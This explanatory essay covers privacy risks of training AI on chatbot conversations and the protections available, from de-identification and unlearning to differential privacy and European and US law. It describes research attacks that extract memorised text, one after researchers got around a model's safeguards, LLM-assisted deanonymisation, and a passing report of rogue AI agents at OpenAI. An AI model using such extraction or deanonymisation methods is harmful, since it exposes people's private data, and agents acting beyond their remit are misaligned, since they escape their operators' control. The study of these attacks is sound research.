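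### What people tell a chatbot

Unlike a blogger, who decides what strangers may read, someone who asks a chatbot for help includes whatever will improve the answer. For a medical or legal question, that often means the most private details, which may also concern other people. For example, a woman who asks how to support her sister after a miscarriage discloses her sister's medical history, and her sister has no privacy setting with which to control how it is used.

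In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found identifying information, such as names, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat. Many of these users were probably thinking about the letter or program they had pasted in, not the names inside it. Software that searches for names and addresses also missed a lot of sensitive material, because a message can reveal someone's drug use or sexual preferences without naming anyone.

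Contact details are less common. In 2025 the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through public links, and found over 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers. People probably disclose more in private than the Post's collection or WildChat shows, since WildChat's users had agreed to publication and the users in the Post's collection had chosen to share a link.

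### Staff, contractors and leaks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have people read some chats. The harm that this kind of access can do is better documented for home cameras. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that an employee of Ring, a camera company that Amazon now owns, had watched thousands of videos of female customers in bedrooms and other private spaces for months until a colleague noticed.

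Without usernames, contractors who read chats would find it harder to spy on a chosen person, but they might still recognise a neighbour from the details. Opting out also doesn't remove earlier chats that were already eligible, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), so users can't fully undo their exposure.

Any stored log can also leak. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) reported a leak of user data in September, while OpenAI was still investigating what its rogue AI agents had done. Storing chats for less time limits what a leak can expose but leaves the developer less data to train on.

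### Text that models repeat

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them were in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details.

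Safety training doesn't remove the memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. Eventually it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

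Later models can repeat much longer texts. In January 2026, *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, after the researchers got around its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% without the researchers having to do this. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before it refused to continue.

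A private chat is much harder to extract from a model than Harry Potter, because the web contains many copies of the book. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates is therefore an effective protection, and it takes little compute. It works less well when a user pastes the same medical history into dozens of chats in slightly different words, or when a developer trains on a small set of chats several times.

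These studies recovered public text because the researchers could check it against the web or a printed book. If a chatbot produced a sentence from a stranger's private chat, an outside researcher would usually be unable to tell. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that models don't repeat private chats.

### Finding the person behind a cleaned record

Removing names from records doesn't always hide whose they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, with a number in place of each username. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname.

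A few ordinary details can together identify a person, even if none of them would alone. Suppose a message mentions a town with 20,000 adults, a job held by one adult in 500 and an illness that affects one adult in 50. If the job and the illness are unrelated, we would expect only 0.8 adults in the town to have both, so the message may point to one person.

Finding the person behind anonymous data used to take a reporter hours or days, but AI agents can now do much of the searching. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI. Tianshi Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available models with web search, which linked six of them to specific scientific papers. In some cases this identified the interviewee. A scientist who describes an unusual experiment is easy to identify because few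 people will have published it.

*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested matching on a larger scale. In its best result, a system based on language models correctly matched 68% of people, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best older method correctly matched almost no one. A company that released cleaned records in 2020 may therefore have judged the risk reasonably at the time and still have exposed people to tools that came later.

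### Chats as evidence in court

Courts can override a user's decision to delete a chat and a developer's promise to delete it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

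The publishers also asked for a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones instead, but according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang rejected that proposal and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: cutting the volume from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, but says it has complied.

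The smaller volume protects regular users less than it seems to. The sample consists of random chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). If there were 20 billion eligible chats, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 1,000 chats from that period would have a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

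The de-identification also led to a dispute. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that the sample was unusable. They said the company had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own checks (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). These are one side's accusations, but redaction heavy enough to make chats unusable for lawyers would probably also leave a developer little to train on.

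Prosecutors can seek chats too. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents that a fraud defendant made with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on what users typed and disclose it to the authorities. A user who accepts such terms may therefore lose legal protection, even if nobody at the company reads the chat.

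### Confidential ideas and the Navier–Stokes dispute

A chat can also contain a valuable idea that identifies nobody, and in September 2026 OpenAI and one of its users had a public dispute over this. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the speed of a flow that starts smooth could grow without limit in a finite time, and there was a $1 million prize for settling the question.

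Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on this line of work. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster wrote that they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By August they had a key result on the Euler equations, a version of the problem without viscosity, and they published it on 7 September.

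OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes itself the next day. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It used a new internal model to work on them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof in about 88 hours.

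Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had access to the pair's Codex sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. He stressed that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. But it added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. On 9 September it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Chavez, whose company sells privacy software, quotes an update from the next day in which OpenAI said an internal review had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't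 have influenced the system, "including through training".

The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI used the drafts, and there are good alternative explanations. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which could explain the similar approach. OpenAI also points out that its solution to the Euler equations doesn't use an outside force, while the pair's does. The rumour explains the timing, and it was valuable in itself because it suggested which problem was worth assigning 10,000 agents to.

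However, outsiders can't check OpenAI's review because the company's training data is private. OpenAI's first answer also shows a limit of de-identification. Removing the mathematicians' names from a draft leaves their method in it, and may make it harder for the developer to tell later whose work it trained on. Leaving the chat out of training protects confidential ideas much better. Developers usually promise this for business accounts, but a researcher with a personal account has to opt out.

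### De-identification and deletion

De-identification is still the most common protection, partly because it is cheap and leaves most of the text intact. But *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) found that a commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The tool was designed to find identifiers, but the symptoms and circumstances it left were often enough to match a cleaned description to its original.

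A developer could instead have a model rewrite each message in general terms. "My daughter's asthma got worse after mould appeared in our flat in Leith" would become "a child's health problem got worse because of damp housing". This is safer, but a model trained on the rewritten message can't learn from it how people in Leith talk about mould, or how mould affects asthma.

A company can erase a chat from its storage in minutes, but removing what a trained model learned from that chat is much harder, because it is spread over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. The only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the chat, which would be too expensive for a single request. A developer can reduce the cost by training separate parts of a system on data from separate groups of users, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part, but each part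 then learns from less data.

Researchers have tried to remove the effects of particular data from models through extra training, a method called machine unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also aimed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models still retained 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding their numbers, a routine way to save memory, the share rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding mostly reversed its effect.

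### Differential privacy

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much an outsider can learn about any one record. Suppose, for example, that a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever asked a chatbot about a mental illness, and each person secretly tosses a coin before answering. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

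If 300 people answer "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second toss. The other 50 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 10% of people have asked. No single answer proves whether that person has asked, because people who have asked answer "yes" 75% of the time and people who haven't do so 25% of the time.

The general definition compares two sets of data that differ in a single record. A training method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

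P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here ε (epsilon) sets how much a record can change the odds of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. In the survey, swapping one person's true answer changes the odds by a factor of at most 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

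A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular chat was in the training data, and then examines the model as closely as they like. Ignoring δ, this is the most their suspicion can rise:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Suspicion rises from 1% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
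| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% |

The guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak on paper, though real attacks usually do much worse than the mathematical limit allows.

Protecting privacy makes the survey's estimate less accurate. The margin of error on the 10% is about six percentage points, compared with two if everyone had told the truth. The researchers would need about nine times as many people to get it down to two.

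To train a language model this way, a developer calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the sum of the changes. The limit stops an unusual example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person, so it is weaker for someone whose information appears in many sequences.

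Differential privacy has smaller drawbacks if a developer pretrains a model normally on public text and applies the technique only when fine-tuning on chats. By then the model has learned the language and has to learn only what the chats add.

### Learning without collecting the chats

Developers can also leave the data on users' devices and train the model there, a method called federated learning. Google uses it to train the word predictions in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Google sends a small model to people's phones, and each phone trains the model on what its owner has typed. The phone returns only the changes to the model's numbers, which Google's servers combine with those from many other phones.

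The model changes that phones send back in federated learning can still reveal the data. Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from such changes in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), so Google adds differential privacy. Federated learning suits a keyboard better than a large chatbot, because a phone can't train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and the developer's servers have to receive the user's message anyway to answer it.

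Another approach is to replace private chats with artificial ones that resemble them. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Kairouz and colleagues used differential privacy to fine-tune a model on user requests, had it write new requests, and selected those that best matched the overall mix of real ones. Models trained on the artificial requests did about as well as models trained on the real ones. Contractors could write answers to the artificial requests without reading anyone's chats.

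Apple announced a related method for email summaries in 2025. Apple generates many artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of users who have opted in. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's real emails and reports, with added noise, which artificial email was closest. Apple learns which topics and styles are common without collecting users' real emails.

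Private synthetic data is a promising way to keep the competitive value of interaction data, because a developer can learn what its users want without storing their private information. It is much less useful as a defence against model collapse, because the artificial requests are themselves generated text, and both the noise and the selection favour common requests.

### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

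Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data. One is consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw. Another is legitimate interest, which doesn't require asking first, but the company must have a lawful purpose that it can't reasonably achieve with less data, and people's rights must not outweigh that purpose. People can object to such use, which is why opt-outs matter so much in Europe.

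Developers prefer legitimate interest because most people don't change their settings. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on public posts. For data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects, legitimate interest isn't enough and companies usually need explicit consent. Chat logs are full of these subjects, and a developer can't reliably find and remove every mention.

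In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, and to let some sensitive data remain if the developer takes precautions. It also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which a record might not count as personal for a company that can't identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. Li's experiment with the scientists' interviews makes it hard to be confident that a company can't identify the people in its records.

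A company also has to tell people what it does with their data. Constantin explains that the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that this duty applies when the company collects the data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its contractors don't see usernames.

Data protection law may also apply to the trained model. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Extraction studies could therefore be used as legal evidence. If a model can repeat someone's medical history, that person may have a right to have it erased, but the developer may have no practical way to erase it.

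### American law and Washington's bill

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC mostly relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. To settle an FTC case, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with any models trained on them. For an AI developer, losing a model could cost far more than the payment. In 2024 the FTC also warned that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to let it train on data it had already collected.

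The states have filled part of the gap. According to *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026), more than 20 states have privacy laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington state in 2019, although Washington has never passed one. Most of these laws protect people as consumers and exclude what they do at work, with California the main exception.

This gap left Spirit Airlines' staff unprotected until their union negotiated safeguards. Washington's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would close it for everyone employed in the state. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, the bill would stop employers from selling workplace records for AI training, even after de-identifying them. Its sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, says the law currently lets employers treat workers' messages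 "like scrap metal".

The strongest argument for including de-identified records is that nobody can guarantee they will stay de-identified. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, the campaign group that supported the Spirit union, makes this argument in WIRED's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. EPIC, quoted in The Seattle Times' *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*, also argues that if employers can sell workers' data, they have a reason to collect as much as possible and keep it indefinitely, which makes every other risk worse.

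The bill would have a drawback, because records of ordinary office work are hard to imitate and AI agents could learn useful skills from them. Wilkins reports that the bill also aims to stop employers from using such data to train their own models. If the final text does that, it could affect Microsoft, which is based in Washington and has used its employees' data to help improve GitHub Copilot. Requiring workers' consent instead would give them most of the same protection while still letting them sell or share the data.

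### Whether protection destroys the value

Privacy protection removes little useful information when a developer wants to learn about behaviour that many users share. Millions of users ask for shorter answers, so a model can learn what they mean even if noise hides each request. The same is true of most patterns that improve a coding assistant. Interaction data can therefore keep its competitive value under strong privacy protection, at least for a company with many users. A start-up with 5,000 users would lose more, because the same amount of noise has a much larger effect on a small dataset.

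Rare information, however, is hard to learn under differential privacy. Suppose only one chat contains a particular dialect word, and a model trained without that chat would produce the word once in a million tries. If the developer includes the chat and trains with ε = 2, the model may produce the word at most 7.4 times in a million, ignoring δ. This prevents the model from learning the word properly, just as it would prevent the model from learning someone's phone number. The guarantee limits the influence of each chat, whether its rare content is valuable or private.

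This loss is partly unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that when data has a long tail, a model may have to memorise single examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Each rare example may be the only one of its kind in the training data, but together these kinds can make up a large share of the data the model is later used on. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that in practice differential privacy lowered accuracy most for groups with few training examples.

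Much of what collapse would remove is rare in the data but not private to any one person. Thousands of people may speak a dialect that makes up one in a million training sentences. The limit on what a model can learn loosens quickly as more people contribute. With five independent chats that each contain the dialect word, the maximum factor rises from 7.4 to about 22,000, and with ten it hardly restricts the model. In practice, the noise means that a model needs many more examples, but a developer with hundreds of users who speak the dialect might be able to protect each of them and still train a model that learns it.

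The conflict between privacy and the value of data is sharpest for knowledge that only a handful of people have, such as the symptoms of a very rare disease. A patient's account may supply what a model lacks, but anyone who knows the patient could recognise it. A developer would do better to ask patients for accounts than to take them from recorded chats. Mozilla's Common Voice project already collects recordings in many less common languages from volunteers who know that the results will be public. A patient group could do the same with accounts its members had checked themselves, and could decide which details to leave out. That would produce far less text than recording every chat, but a few good descriptions may be enough if the model's training data contains none.
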